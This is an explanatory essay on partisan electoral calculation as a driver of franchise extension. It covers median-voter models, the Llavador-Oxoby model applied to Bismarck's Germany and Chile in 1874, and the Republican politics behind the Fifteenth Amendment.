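# Partisan electoral calculation as a driver of suffrage reform

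## Why a party in power might want new voters

The franchise, or suffrage, is the legal right to vote. Enfranchisement gives that right to people who lacked it, and disfranchisement takes it away. Most of the first countries to hold national elections let only a select group of men vote. Over the next century and a half, nearly all of them extended the vote to poorer men and then to women, usually in stages and sometimes with reversals. One explanation is partisan electoral calculation, meaning that politicians backed or resisted changes to the franchise because of how they expected them to affect their own party. Scholars have applied this explanation to Britain's Reform Act of 1867, which gave urban working men the vote, the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870, which barred American states from denying the vote on grounds of race, and the many laws that enfranchised women.

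Franchise reform is puzzling because it normally needs the votes of legislators who won their seats under the old franchise. They already have an electorate that put them in office, and any new voter may support a rival. New voters also want things from government, and existing voters will have to pay for some of those things.

### The median voter problem

Economists usually state the puzzle in terms of the median voter, the person with half the electorate on each side of an issue. Suppose five people vote on a tax rate, with the proceeds shared equally. Poorer people want a higher rate, because they pay less in and get the same back. From richest to poorest, the five want rates of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent, and each prefers whichever rate on offer is closer to their own. The median voter's choice, 15 percent, beats any other rate in a head-to-head vote. For example, it wins three votes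 to two against either 10 or 20 percent.

If two poorer people who want 30 and 35 percent now gain the vote, the middle voter of the seven wants 20 percent, and 20 beats 15 by four votes to three.

Three of the original five voters, those who want 5, 10 and 15 percent, are worse off at 20 than at 15, so a majority would vote against letting the two in. Whatever the numbers, an extension that moves the median hurts the old median voter and everyone on the side the median moves away from. This is why Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, note that in the standard model more than half of the existing electorate would oppose it. Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, ask why elites would choose a wider franchise if it means a poorer median voter and more redistribution of income.

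But look at the two voters who want 20 and 25 percent. Under the old franchise they lose to the other three. Under the new one they get 20 percent. If a party that represents them ever gains control of the legislature, perhaps because of some issue other than tax, or because the seats are unevenly spread, it has a reason to change the electorate before its luck runs out. So the puzzle is hardest for an elite with a single interest. Once the people who already vote are divided among themselves, one side may gain from company. (Llavador and Oxoby build a formal model on such a division, between landowners and industrialists.)

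### Key and Schattschneider

The American political scientist V. O. Key wrote in a 1958 textbook that where there is competition for power, "some of those within the privileged circle will hope for allies" and will find them by admitting friends from outside. McConnaughy (2013) quotes the passage in *Bringing Politics Back In*.

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider called the struggle for the ballot "a by-product of the system of party conflict" (quoted in Valelly 2016, *How Suffrage Politics Made—and Makes—America*). He saw parties as entrepreneurs enlarging their market. In his account, drawing in bystanders was a good way to win a fight, and parties that kept doing this to each other ended up with universal suffrage. He thought the new voters deserved about as much credit for this as toothpaste buyers do for the growth of the toothpaste market.

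Valelly also puts parties at the centre of the story but thinks Schattschneider's thesis is too strong. In the United States, at least, mass voting came before stable, disciplined party organisations and helped to create them. A dataset of early American elections that Philip Lampi compiled shows turnout reaching 70 percent in some states before 1824, with women and Black Americans voting in several places. The toothpaste comparison also leaves out suffrage movements, which lobbied politicians, set party agendas and helped to mobilise voters. Valelly reports that when historians can recover what politicians said to each other about suffrage, they find forecasts mixed with deep uncertainty and sincere views about rights. It is much easier to defend the weaker thesis that party politicians decide, but not alone or on electoral grounds only.

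McConnaughy accepts Key's premise about competition, but only as a necessary condition. Enlarging the electorate gives a party more people to persuade and organise, which meant handing out more favours in the days of political machines and means more advertising now. Because this burden is certain and the benefit is only a forecast, a party that wins comfortably has no reason to take it on. McConnaughy also distinguishes two kinds of enfranchisement that Key treats as one. In strategic enfranchisement, a party admits a group to win that group's votes, while in programmatic enfranchisement it does so because voters it already depends on demand the reform. McConnaughy thinks the programmatic kind has been far more common in the United States, so a party can act from electoral fear without expecting anything from the new voters.

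### Seats, policy and credit

Even where a party does have the newcomers in mind, the claim that it "expected to benefit" can mean several different things.

It may want to win seats. This takes more than a vague hope that the new voters lean its way. Take a party with 480 votes out of 1,000, and suppose a reform adds 200 voters. To get past half of the new total of 1,200 it needs more than 120 of the 200, or over 60 percent of them. A party that starts with 520 votes stays ahead so long as it gets more than 80, or 40 percent. The same group can therefore be a poor rescue for a party that is behind and a tolerable risk for one that is ahead. (Seats complicate this further, since votes piled up in safe districts win nothing.)

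A party may also want new voters because they will help it change policy. In Llavador and Oxoby's account, parties represent economic interests within the elite and want an electorate that will support the policies those interests favour. They distinguish this motive from that of power-hungry politicians who trade the franchise for votes. In 1874, for example, Chilean conservatives pushed to extend the vote to poorer people in agriculture, whom they considered supportive of conservative policies, and a period of policy favourable to farm and mineral exports followed. A party that gets the electorate it wants for its policies will usually win seats too, but it can also get its policy without winning office. In the seven-voter example, the 20 percent tax rate wins whichever party proposes it. A party that cares about the tax rate can therefore be satisfied when its rival adopts 20 percent and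 takes office, though a party that cares about office would have gained nothing.

Third, the party may want credit for a reform it thinks is coming anyway. *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) gives the example of Canada's federal Conservatives, who associated themselves with women's suffrage in 1917–18 so as not to lose out at the next election. A party can have this motive without believing that women lean Conservative, as long as it believes that women will soon be voting and will remember who opposed the reform. Such a party would have left the franchise alone if it had thought it could, so a party's late vote for a reform is poor evidence that it expected to win most of the new voters.

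### What should turn up in the record

If partisan calculation drives franchise reform, it should leave traces that other causes would not, or not so regularly.

1. **Party positions should follow expected votes more closely than ideology.** Teele looked at who was in power when 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia gave women the vote, and found leaders of the left, centre and right in nearly equal numbers. (In Latin America alone the left was ahead, with seven of twelve.) This is good evidence against the idea that conservatism as such kept women from voting. It is weaker evidence that expected votes did the work, since a leader can preside over a reform without having wanted it. Chile fits better, because conservatives there had a specific forecast: they thought the Catholic Church had a "feminine reserve" of supporters among the women who could not yet vote.

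2. **Timing should follow close competition.** Reform should come when a party that has the power to pass it is also in danger of losing. Teele's example is Québec, where the Liberal Party hoped to win with women's votes as an election approached, and in 1939 moved from resisting suffrage to accepting it. A slow change in public attitudes would struggle to explain a reversal that quick.

3. **Legislators should draw the legal line so that likely supporters fall inside it.** Norway gave all men the vote in 1898, but in 1907 it admitted only women with property. The British reform of 1918 let in older and wealthier women. In Teele's reading, conservative parties that could no longer block reform insisted on terms that would not put them at an extreme disadvantage.

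4. **Parties should change sides when their forecasts change.** Llavador and Oxoby mention the Danish Liberal prime minister J. C. Christensen, who froze electoral reform on suspecting that the Liberals would not gain from it. The same reasoning can also run backwards into disfranchisement. Conservatives in France in 1850 and in Canada in 1885 cut the electorate down to one that conservative voters dominated.

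These examples illustrate the patterns but don't establish how common they are, and some fit more than one motive. Llavador and Oxoby cite Christensen's freeze in support of a theory about policy, but it seems to fit a worry about seats just as well.

The record is also hard to interpret because politicians have reasons to hide what they want. According to Janda's *Issue Orientation*, parties that think they would lose votes from an extension of the suffrage can be expected to avoid the subject in public and try to suppress it in private. Recorded votes can exaggerate support. McConnaughy describes how an American legislator could sponsor a suffrage bill, vote it out of committee and even vote for it on the floor, while trusting that a later stage or a referendum would kill it.

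It is also circular to infer that a party expected to gain merely because it extended the vote. A test needs evidence of what the party expected before the decision, from letters, debates or newspapers. It also needs cases where a party expected new voters to hurt it and held back.

### Where the explanation can apply

Partisan calculation needs parties, an existing electorate, and legislators who are free to decide. Many countries lacked at least one of these when women got the vote. Teele sorts the countries that have granted women's suffrage into four routes:

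| Route | Share of countries | How women got the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 44% | Some men already had it, and women followed later |
| Imposed | 28% | A colonial power or an occupying power decreed it |
| Universal | 15% | Men and women got it together, when the country first introduced voting |
| Hybrid | 14% | Some men voted early on, and a new constitution later admitted everyone, often after a dictatorship |

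Teele offers the electoral argument only for the gradual cases, where sitting politicians had seats to defend and could consider how women's votes would affect them. Where suffrage was imposed, the people who made the decision would never face the new voters. In the universal cases, no party had an older, narrower electorate to protect. The distinction is not strict, since the founders of a state can also calculate electoral advantage. When Bismarck promoted universal male suffrage in the North German Confederation, he expected peasants to vote as their landlords and employers wished. Still, if Teele's count is right, electoral calculation explains little about women's suffrage in roughly half of the world's countries. Even in the gradual cases, Teele argues that reform required a strong women's movement as well as electoral competition, partly because the movement gave politicians information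 about how women might vote.

Those percentages concern women, and the pattern for class is different. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) analysed suffrage extensions statistically across the whole world, from the beginning of representative institutions. Przeworski argues that poorer men fought for the vote and won it. Different parties then organised them, and those parties treated women's suffrage as a means of electoral competition. On this view, partisan calculation is unlikely to explain the Reform Act of 1867, which was about class, but may well explain women's suffrage. The statistics exclude the United States because its states set different rules. Valelly argues that the American pattern was different in any case, because the country had mass parties very early and no working-class insurrections that threatened the regime.

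### The rivals

Several other explanations compete or combine with this one. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites extended the vote to head off revolution, because doing so committed them to future redistribution in a way that a handout today could not. Lizzeri and Persico argue that much of the elite wanted a larger electorate for its own benefit, since politicians who face more voters gain less from private favours and more from public goods such as clean water. Many historians, and most feminist political scientists and sociologists who study particular countries, give more weight to the campaigns of the women who demanded the vote. Other scholars point to women's part in wars, or to industrialisation. In *Redefining the Nation*, Bateman allows for both party advantage and the threat of revolt, but argues that neither can explain which groups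 got the vote without the ideas that lawmakers and the public shared about who belonged to the political community.

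## How choosing the electorate changes policy: a formal model

In a formal model published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2005, Llavador and Oxoby show how a party in power can change policy by choosing who may vote.

### Four groups and one tax

Landlords own the farmland, capitalists own the industry, and workers have only their labour. Workers differ in skill and can move freely between farm and factory. Farms pay every worker the same wage but factories pay by skill, so the more skilled workers go into industry and earn more there. (This difference in income matters a great deal later on.)

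The government taxes all income at a single rate and spends the money on whatever makes industry more productive, such as railways or schools. The tax rate is the only policy people disagree about.

Landlords want a tax rate of zero because they pay the tax and because a growing industry draws workers off the land, which raises the wages landlords must pay. Industrial workers want a positive rate because a more productive industry pays them more. They all want the same rate, since their gains and their taxes rise with skill in the same proportion. Agricultural workers gain only indirectly, when farms raise wages to keep them. They may want a rate of zero or a low positive one, but it is always lower than the rate industrial workers want.

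Capitalists also want a positive rate, but they disagree about how high. Write θ for a capitalist's other income, π for the profit from industry and τ for the tax rate. The capitalist takes home (1 − τ)(θ + π(τ)). Raising the rate slightly brings in extra profit, of which the capitalist keeps (1 − τ)π′(τ), and costs θ + π(τ) in extra tax. The best rate is the one where these are equal:

(1 − τ)π′(τ) = θ + π(τ)

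Every capitalist makes the same profit, but those with a larger θ pay more tax, so richer capitalists want lower tax rates. Llavador and Oxoby assume that the median capitalist is rich enough to want a lower rate than industrial workers do.

There are two parties. One cares about the income of the median landlord and the other about the income of the median capitalist. Each round then goes as follows:

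1. The party in power sets the minimum income that a worker needs in order to vote. Landlords and capitalists can always vote.
2. The parties fight an election. Both offer the median voter's favourite tax rate, so each has an even chance of winning.
3. The winner applies that rate. If it is above zero, industry becomes more productive and wages rise. The winner also gets to set the income threshold for the next election.

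The winner of that election gains the right to choose the next electorate, but it gets no better policy than the loser, since both parties offer the same rate.

### A society of 100 people

Suppose there are 10 landlords, 20 capitalists, 25 industrial workers and 45 agricultural workers. The landlords and agricultural workers want a rate of zero. Capitalist 1 wants the lowest rate among the capitalists and capitalist 20 the highest, so their median falls between capitalists 10 and 11. The industrial workers want a higher rate than the capitalists do.

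| Who votes | Voters | Where the median falls |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords and capitalists (the elite) | 30 | Between capitalists 5 and 6 |
| The elite and 10 industrial workers | 40 | Between capitalists 10 and 11 |
| The elite and all 25 industrial workers | 55 | At someone who wants more than the median capitalist |
| Everyone | 100 | At zero |

When only the elite votes, the ten landlords make the median voter a capitalist who wants a lower rate than most capitalists do. Giving the vote to ten industrial workers offsets the landlords, and the capitalist party gets exactly the rate it wants. An eleventh worker would start to push the rate too high, so the party enfranchises only ten.

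In Llavador and Oxoby's Proposition 3, a capitalist party admits workers only until the median capitalist becomes the median voter. If there are too few industrial workers to offset the landlords, and agricultural workers want low taxes, the party admits the industrial workers and waits for industry to grow. Growth can also widen the electorate without a new law, because rising wages bring more workers above a fixed threshold for voting. They give the example of Sweden, where the share of men with the vote rose between 1872 and 1908 from 21 to 45 percent in the towns and from 22 to 33 percent in the countryside.

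The landlord party has a starker choice, either to keep all workers out or to let all of them in (Proposition 2). In the example, 55 of the 100 people want a rate of zero, so the party does best by letting everyone vote. It would do just as well by admitting only the agricultural workers, but any income threshold low enough for them also admits the better-paid industrial workers. It can't admit just some of the agricultural workers either, because they all earn the same wage. If it stops partway, it adds only industrial workers, who want higher taxes.

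Universal suffrage helps the landlord party only if agricultural workers outnumber industrial ones. With 35 of each, 45 people want zero, the median falls between capitalists 5 and 6 again, and the party might as well have kept the vote within the elite. (If landlords outnumber capitalists, the elite alone already gives the party a rate of zero, and it has no reason to admit anyone.)

So when conservatives extend the vote at all, they can be expected to extend it further than liberals do, and to do so early, while most workers are still in agriculture.

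### Eleven countries

Llavador and Oxoby compared their predictions with the history of eleven countries, mostly between 1850 and the First World War. They sorted ten of the countries by social structure, and put three of these in different groups at different dates.

| Social structure | Prediction | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Landed interests dominate, or the elite has no economic split | No extension, low growth | France, Italy, Spain; Argentina before 1912, Canada before 1898, Chile before 1874, Germany before 1867 |
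| Capitalists, but few industrial workers | Universal suffrage, low growth | Germany after 1867, Chile after 1874, Argentina after 1912 |
| Capitalists and many industrial workers | Gradual extension, high growth | Britain, Sweden, Switzerland |

Llavador and Oxoby discuss Denmark without placing it in a group. When the Danish Liberals froze electoral reform after coming to power in 1901, the people they kept out were likely supporters of the Social Democrats, who were already winning over a growing working class. This fits the prediction that a liberal party stops extending the vote once further voters would hurt it. But the fit depends partly on Llavador and Oxoby counting a party with many independent farmers as the capitalist side. They do the same with Sweden's Agrarian Party, arguing that its economic interests were those of the liberal party in their model.

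A sample like this can show that parties have sometimes behaved as the model predicts, but not how common the behaviour was or that class structure caused it. It can also be evidence against the claim that elites extend the vote only under threat from below, since several of these reforms came without much working-class pressure. Llavador and Oxoby grouped the countries already knowing the outcomes, and some countries fit their groups poorly. In Britain's group, liberals are supposed to favour extension and conservatives to oppose it, yet they describe British Conservatives as favouring the broader franchise. They left out the United States because state-level rules made it too hard to analyse. They also concede that the model can't explain the later reforms in northern Europe that combined large extensions with high growth.

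The evidence for the model's most distinctive prediction, that conservatives will choose universal suffrage, comes from only three countries. Two of them, Germany and Chile, are more complicated than the model allows.

### Bismarck's Germany

Bismarck, Prussia's conservative prime minister, introduced universal male suffrage in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the German Empire in 1871. In Prussian elections between 1858 and 1866, liberals had drawn their strongest support from the urban economic elite. Llavador and Oxoby interpret Bismarck's reform as a way to bypass the liberals by appealing to a rural majority.

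Bismarck made such a forecast. Delbrueck (1912), in *Bismarck's Last Political Idea*, cites a letter of April 1866 in which Bismarck defended universal suffrage on the grounds that the people were loyal to the monarchy. Loyalty is not a view about taxes, but Llavador and Oxoby argue that it has the same effect if peasants vote with their landlords out of religion or loyalty to the king.

There was also a diplomatic motive. *Prussia's Federal Reform Proposal (April 9, 1866)*, a commentary in the online collection German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), describes how Prussia proposed an all-German parliament elected by universal suffrage. Bismarck knew that Austria, Prussia's rival for leadership of the German states, could not accept such a parliament. The proposal was also meant to appeal to liberals and nationalists, an odd aim for a measure designed to swamp liberalism. Many German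 liberals would have preferred to give extra weight to wealth and education, but according to the commentary they still celebrated the new suffrage.

If Bismarck did mean to swamp the liberals, it took a long time. Liberal parties still won a majority in the national parliament, the Reichstag, in 1877. They lost it the next year. *The German Elections in the 1870s* (Lehmann-Hasemeyer 2010) finds that the votes that turned Germany towards protectionism came from floating voters in agriculture rather than new voters, so the rural voters on whom the conservative strategy depended were evidently not a fixed bloc.

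The policy that followed is also hard to fit on a single scale with landlords at one end and industry at the other. As *The Rise of German Protectionism in The 1870s* records, Germany put tariffs on a wide variety of industrial and agricultural goods in 1879, so both landlords and industry could benefit. It is also strange to class Germany after 1867 as low-growth, since it was one of the world's leading industrial powers by 1914.

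### Chile in 1874

Chile looks more promising for the model because a Conservative deputy, Zorobabel Rodríguez, wrote the key clause, according to *Building Aspects of Democracy Before Democracy* (Valenzuela 1996). Under the clause, officials had to presume that anyone who could read and write had the income legally required to vote.

The required income had never been very high, and Valenzuela argues that most working men could meet it. The difficulty was proving their income to the officials who ran registration. These officials usually owed their posts to the government, and they could accept one man's papers and reject another's. Landowners mostly paid their labourers in kind, with access to land and pasture, so these men had few papers to show. Conservatives were strong among the landowners of Chile's Central Valley and stood to gain if the labourers could register.

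The number of registered voters tripled, from 49,047 in 1872 to 148,737 in 1878, and the share who worked in agriculture rose from 34.0 to 47.7 percent. In Rancagua, a Central Valley district where the party was strong, the number of voters rose fivefold, and about two-thirds of them now worked in agriculture.

So far this is what Llavador and Oxoby would expect, except that the Conservatives pursued the reform from opposition. They had broken with the governing Liberals and faced almost certain defeat in elections that the government would run. They therefore formed a temporary majority with some dissident Liberals and the anticlerical Radicals, with whom they disagreed about nearly everything else. According to *The Roots of Strong Democracies* (Madrid 2025), the president and his ministers objected to the reform but had to accept a compromise because their coalition had split.

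Madrid also finds that Chile's parties divided mainly over the Church and differed little in their economic interests. If that is right, Chile lacked the economic split within the elite that the model assumes. The reform also did not bring universal suffrage, since only about 35 percent of adult men could read and write.

A new median voter is also a doubtful explanation for the policies that followed. Liberals held the presidency until 1891 and manipulated elections for much of that time. In 1882, when the Conservatives boycotted the vote in protest, the government took 102 of the 109 seats in the lower house.

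Chile is still good evidence for partisan calculation in a broader sense. In Madrid's account, parties became keen on electoral reform when they left government and lost interest when they returned. José Manuel Balmaceda wrote a well-known tract in favour of free elections and then, as president, worked aggressively to control elections. But this is nearly the reverse of the model, in which the party in power extends the suffrage.

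### Uncertain voters and low turnout

Llavador and Oxoby assume that parties know what each group wants and that everyone who can vote does. In the 100-person example, the landlord party's plan depends heavily on both assumptions.

Suppose first that some of the 45 agricultural workers turn out to want the same rate as industrial workers. If ten do, only 45 people in the whole society want a rate of zero, the median is back between capitalists 5 and 6, and the landlord party has gained nothing from universal suffrage. If more than ten do, the party would have been better off keeping the vote within the elite.

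Now suppose that all the agricultural workers want a tax rate of zero but some don't vote, while everyone else does. The landlord party gets that rate only if at least 36 of the 45 vote. If fewer than 25 vote, they no longer offset the 25 industrial workers, and the tax is higher than under the old franchise.

This was a practical worry in Chile. Voters had to register again before each electoral year, during two weeks in November when the offices opened for four hours a day, and then keep a certificate until polling day. In 1878, 148,737 men registered, but Madrid puts the number of votes cast in the 1879 legislative elections at 104,041. A party with landowners who could organise their labourers had an advantage unrelated to what the median citizen wanted.

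The strategy can still be rational despite these problems, but a cautious landlord party would want a large rural majority before trying it.

### When new voters choose the next electorate

A deeper problem is the assumption that an incumbent can set the rule freely. In Llavador and Oxoby's model, a party needs to look only one election ahead, because its chance of winning is always one half and the winner can choose the electorate again. Taken literally, the model implies that the franchise in the example would jump between 100 voters under the landlord party and 40 under the capitalist party, at least until industry grew enough to change the numbers.

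Parties have sometimes taken the vote away, but they can't count on being able to. According to GHDI, Prussia could not withdraw its promise of a broadly based national parliament once it had made it. If new voters keep the vote, they will help decide who gets it next.

Jack and Lagunoff (2006), in *Dynamic enfranchisement*, model how choosing the electorate changes policy. In their model, the median voter, rather than a party, chooses the next electorate. That electorate's median voter then chooses the one after, so no extension is final.

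The median voter already chooses the policy, so the only reason to give up power is that other people may then behave differently. They might work harder or invest more if they trusted future taxes to suit them, or they might stay out of a revolt. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of revolution, widening the franchise commits the median voter in a way that a promise could not. Jack and Lagunoff prove that an extension happens if and only if citizens' private decisions bring the current median voter a net benefit at the margin. The size of the extension depends on the size of that benefit, which helps to explain why real extensions have so often been partial and gradual.

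In the 100-person example, nobody's behaviour changes, so by this reasoning the median voter under the elite franchise would reject both parties' plans. Llavador and Oxoby assume a party can overrule that voter.

Even a party with that power may hold back. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, illustrate why with an absolute monarchy whose elite would prefer a constitutional one. But a constitutional monarchy would give power to the middle class, which would then move to full democracy, the worst of the three outcomes for the elite.

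Suppose the elite gets 5 a year under absolute monarchy, 7 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy, and that constitutional monarchy would last one year before democracy replaced it. Compared with keeping absolute monarchy, the elite would gain 2 in the first year of reform and lose 3 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, absolute monarchy is worth 5/(1 − δ) and reform is worth 7 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Absolute monarchy is worth more whenever δ is above 0.4, so an elite that cares even moderately about the future rejects a reform that would benefit it at first. It would accept the same reform if something guaranteed that constitutional monarchy would last, so a barrier to the next extension of the suffrage can make the current one easier.

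The capitalist party in the 100-person example could face the same problem. Admitting ten industrial workers gives it the tax rate it wants. But those ten might start their own party, which Llavador and Oxoby's two-party model rules out, and that party might one day govern in a coalition. It would then want to admit the other 15 industrial workers, which would raise the tax rate above what the median capitalist wants. If the capitalist party thinks this likely enough, it should keep the franchise as it is and accept a tax rate slightly lower than it wants. The Danish Liberals had more reason than most to think it likely in 1901, because the workers' party already existed.

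## What a party needs before it acts: the Fifteenth Amendment

Llavador and Oxoby's model lets a party change the electorate as soon as it takes office. American parties have rarely had it so easy, and McConnaughy's *Bringing Politics Back In* starts from the obstacles. It argues that strategic enfranchisement, or admitting a group for its votes, requires three conditions at the same time:

1. Information: the party has good reason to think the group will vote for it reliably, as a bloc. A group looks more like a bloc if its members share an economic position and have recognised leaders. Irish Catholic immigrants in the nineteenth century are an example, since class, culture and the Church tied them to Irish Americans who could already vote.
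2. Incentive: the party is in real danger of losing.
3. Capacity: the party has enough seats to change the law by itself, because its rival has no reason to help.

### Why the conditions rarely coincide

A party seldom meets the second and third conditions at the same time. American states mostly set voter qualifications in their constitutions, and amending one often takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, sometimes in two successive sessions. A party with that many seats seldom fears losing the next election.

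Even a supermajority may not be enough to pass a suffrage reform. The bill goes first to a committee, where a few opponents can refuse to act on it or rewrite it so that it will fail. Party leaders then decide whether it reaches the floor. Many changes also need a referendum, and McConnaughy describes how politicians who want a reform to fail can hold the vote at a low-turnout special election, word the question confusingly, or put it on the same ballot as a measure such as prohibition that brings out hostile voters. The people who would gain from the reform can't vote against the politicians who do this.

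Every legislator would have to win over the larger electorate, so a small group of enthusiasts can't pass a suffrage reform while their colleagues focus on other things, as they might with a bill that burdens only a few people.

People who have never voted have no voting record, so a party also has little information about how they would vote. It usually has to guess from their class or religion, or from what their leaders say.

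### The Republicans in 1869

McConnaughy offers the Fifteenth Amendment as a prime example of all three conditions holding at once. Congress passed the amendment in February 1869, and the states ratified it within a year. It forbids the United States or any state to deny citizens the vote because of race, colour or previous enslavement.

The incentive came from the presidential election of November 1868. The Republican candidate, Ulysses S. Grant, won California, Connecticut and Indiana by less than 3 percent and lost New York, New Jersey and Oregon. Grant was famous as the general who had won the Civil War, and a less famous candidate might have done worse.

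The party also had unusually good information about how Black men would vote. In 1867 Congress had enfranchised Black men in ten of the eleven former Confederate states as one of the terms for those states' return to the Union. Republicans could therefore see how a large share of Black men voted before deciding whether to enfranchise the rest. Crum (2020) finds that the new Southern voters backed the party overwhelmingly and that Republicans expected them to continue. Crum's *The Unabridged Fifteenth Amendment* (2024) attributes Grant's lead in the national popular vote to these men.

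Republicans had enough seats to pass an amendment, with three-quarters of the House and 57 of the 66 occupied seats in the Senate, where two-thirds was 44. But they disagreed over what it should say. The Radical wing wanted to abolish property and literacy tests and protect the right to hold office, while moderates wanted only a ban on racial discrimination. West Coast Republicans opposed any wording that might one day enfranchise Chinese immigrants. A broader amendment would also have threatened Rhode Island's property requirement, which kept most naturalised citizens, chiefly Irish Catholics, from voting. Congress passed the moderates' narrow version, by 39 votes to 13 in the Senate.

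Time was short as well. Congress had two months left when the debate began, and the Republicans would have a smaller majority in the next House. Seventeen Republican state legislatures would still be sitting in March, and could ratify before their members next faced the voters. (Ratification by legislatures also meant that no state had to hold a referendum.)

Ratification required 28 of the 37 states. Congress had already enfranchised Black men in ten Southern states, and if all ten had refused, the amendment would have fallen one state short even with every other state in favour. Congress made ratification a condition of readmission for four of them. The other six ratified without that condition, and Crum (2024), in *Rewarding Loyalty and the Fifteenth Amendment*, argues that the amendment could not have passed without those six states or the Black men who voted in them. The first enfranchisement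 therefore supplied much of the information and some of the capacity for the second, which a party starting from nothing would have lacked.

### Different risks in the North and South

According to McConnaughy, Black suffrage appealed to Northern Republicans partly because Southern Black voters were far away. These voters were numerous enough to defeat Southern Democrats, but Northern politicians would never have to answer to them. If the forecast had been wrong, a congressman from Ohio would have lost some allies in Washington but kept his own voters.

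This fits the law of 1867 better than the amendment, because few Southern men gained the vote from the amendment. Crum estimates that Congress had enfranchised about 80 percent of the country's Black men by early 1867. Gillette, in *Fifteenth Amendment (Framing And Ratification)*, counts twenty states where Black men could vote in January 1869: the ten under the 1867 law, Tennessee, all of New England except Connecticut, and four in the Midwest.

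| Region | Black men's vote in January 1869 | Effect of the amendment | Main risk for Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Confederate states | Already legal | Made it harder to take away | Losing these voters if the amendment failed |
| Border states (slave states that had stayed in the Union) | Not legal | Added many voters in closely fought states | A white backlash, with many new votes to offset it |
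| Most of the North and West | Not legal, with exceptions | Added few voters | A white backlash, with few new votes to offset it |

In an imaginary Northern state with 100,000 voters, 51,000 are Republicans and 49,000 are Democrats. If the amendment adds 1,000 Black men who all vote Republican, the party's lead grows from 2,000 to 3,000. But each white Republican who switches to the Democrats cuts the lead by two, so 500 switches, fewer than one in a hundred of the party's old voters, would wipe out the gain. In a border state with 10,000 new voters, it would take 5,000.

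### Gillette against the Coxes

Historians have argued for decades over which side of this sum mattered more to Republicans.

William Gillette argues in *The Right to Vote* (1965) that party advantage drove the Fifteenth Amendment. In his account, moderate Republicans wanted first to enfranchise Black men in the North and only second to protect those in the South. His evidence is that Republicans widely expected Black men to vote for them as a bloc, and that those men could decide close elections in the border states.

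The debates contain some direct evidence of such forecasts. When Representative George Boutwell and Senator Charles Sumner argued in 1869 for a law to enfranchise Black men nationwide, they listed how many new Republican voters it would create. These lists are better evidence than there is for most claims about partisan calculation, because they were made before the decision. They are also slightly awkward for Gillette, because Sumner had been calling for Black suffrage since the start of Reconstruction and would presumably have supported it without the numbers. But they do suggest what Sumner thought would persuade other Republicans.

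LaWanda Cox and John Cox replied in 1967 that Republicans acted on conviction, despite the danger of a white backlash. Republicans had good reason to fear one. Voters rejected Black suffrage in referendums in Connecticut, Wisconsin and Minnesota in 1865, and in Ohio, Kansas and Minnesota in 1867. Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts warned that the party had lost a quarter of a million votes over the issue, according to a suffragist history reproduced in Infoplease's *Negro Suffrage as a Political Necessity*. In New York, a Republican legislature ratified the amendment in 1869, and the party lost control of the legislature that autumn.

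These defeats make it hard to believe that Republicans expected an easy electoral gain from Northern Black voters. But a party can take a risk for gain as well as for principle, and the Republicans tried to limit this one. Their 1868 platform promised Black suffrage in the South and left the loyal states to decide for themselves. They pushed for a national rule only after the election, in a session of Congress that was about to end, and through a constitutional amendment, which avoided referendums. Moderates also rejected Boutwell's proposed law, partly because they feared that voters would punish them for it. This caution could have come from electoral calculation, or from sincere support for Black suffrage among politicians who wanted to stay in office.

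Places where Republicans had little to gain are more informative. Iowa was safely Republican and had few Black residents, so McConnaughy's incentive condition did not hold there, yet its voters approved Black suffrage in 1868. Dykstra, in *The Issue Squarely Met*, sees this as a vote for racial justice by people who mostly still held racist views. (Minnesota also approved it that year, at the third attempt.)

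Nebraska is another such case. In 1866 Congress tried to admit Nebraska as a state even though it barred its tiny Black population from voting. Mark Graber's *Punish Treason, Reward Loyalty* (2023) uses this to argue that Republicans put party before racial equality. Crum replies that Graber's account stops too early. After the 1866 elections strengthened the Radicals, Congress required Nebraska to enfranchise Black men and overrode the president's veto to admit it on those terms. Republicans wanted Nebraska's two Senate seats, but enfranchising its few Black men brought them hardly any votes.

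Crum concludes that ideological and partisan interests converged. That seems right, though the two probably explain different things. Conviction explains why a core of Radicals kept pressing the issue through years of defeat, and why the party acted in places like Nebraska. Partisan advantage better explains why moderates who had accepted state control in 1868 changed their minds within months of a close election. Since the amendment needed a two-thirds vote in Congress, it probably needed both kinds of supporter.

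A third motive was to preserve Congress's power over voting laws in the Southern states, which it was losing as they returned to the Union. John Mabry Mathews, writing in the early twentieth century, thought the amendment's main purpose was to give Congress a new basis for that power. This motive is hard to classify as principled or partisan, because in the South of 1869 the same measure protected both Black citizens and Republican seats, and a Republican could want it for either reason.

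### Enforcement in the 1870s

The amendment gave Republicans constitutional grounds to protect their Southern voters, and at first they used them. In 1870 and 1871 Congress passed the Enforcement Acts, which made it a federal crime to interfere with the right to vote, and Grant sent troops against the Ku Klux Klan.

But protecting voters against organised violence, unlike passing a law, takes effort for as long as the violence continues. Northern voters paid for the protection and saw little direct benefit. In 1874, in the middle of a severe depression, Republicans lost almost half of their 199 House seats while the Democrats went from 88 to 182, according to Macmillan's *Reconstruction Rolled Back*. The next year armed groups set out to keep Republicans from voting in Mississippi. The governor, Adelbert Ames, asked for federal troops, but the Grant administration refused. John R. Lynch,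 a Black congressman from Mississippi, later recalled Grant explaining that Ohio Republicans had warned they would lose their own state election if he sent troops.

Republicans again faced a risk in the North, while the benefit in the South was shrinking because Democrats were destroying it by force. Each state Democrats retook left fewer Republican officials and voters for the federal government to protect.

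Historians differ on how much of the retreat was a choice. *The Republican Retreat from Reconstruction* describes many Republicans in Congress as having put expediency above principle by 1875. Etcheson, in an essay for Liberty Fund, puts more weight on the fact that the party was divided and could not keep the huge majorities it had held just after the war. Both accounts can be true. With Democrats in control of the House from 1875, Republicans could not have passed stronger laws even if they had all wanted to. But Grant still commanded the army, so the refusal to send troops to Mississippi was a choice.

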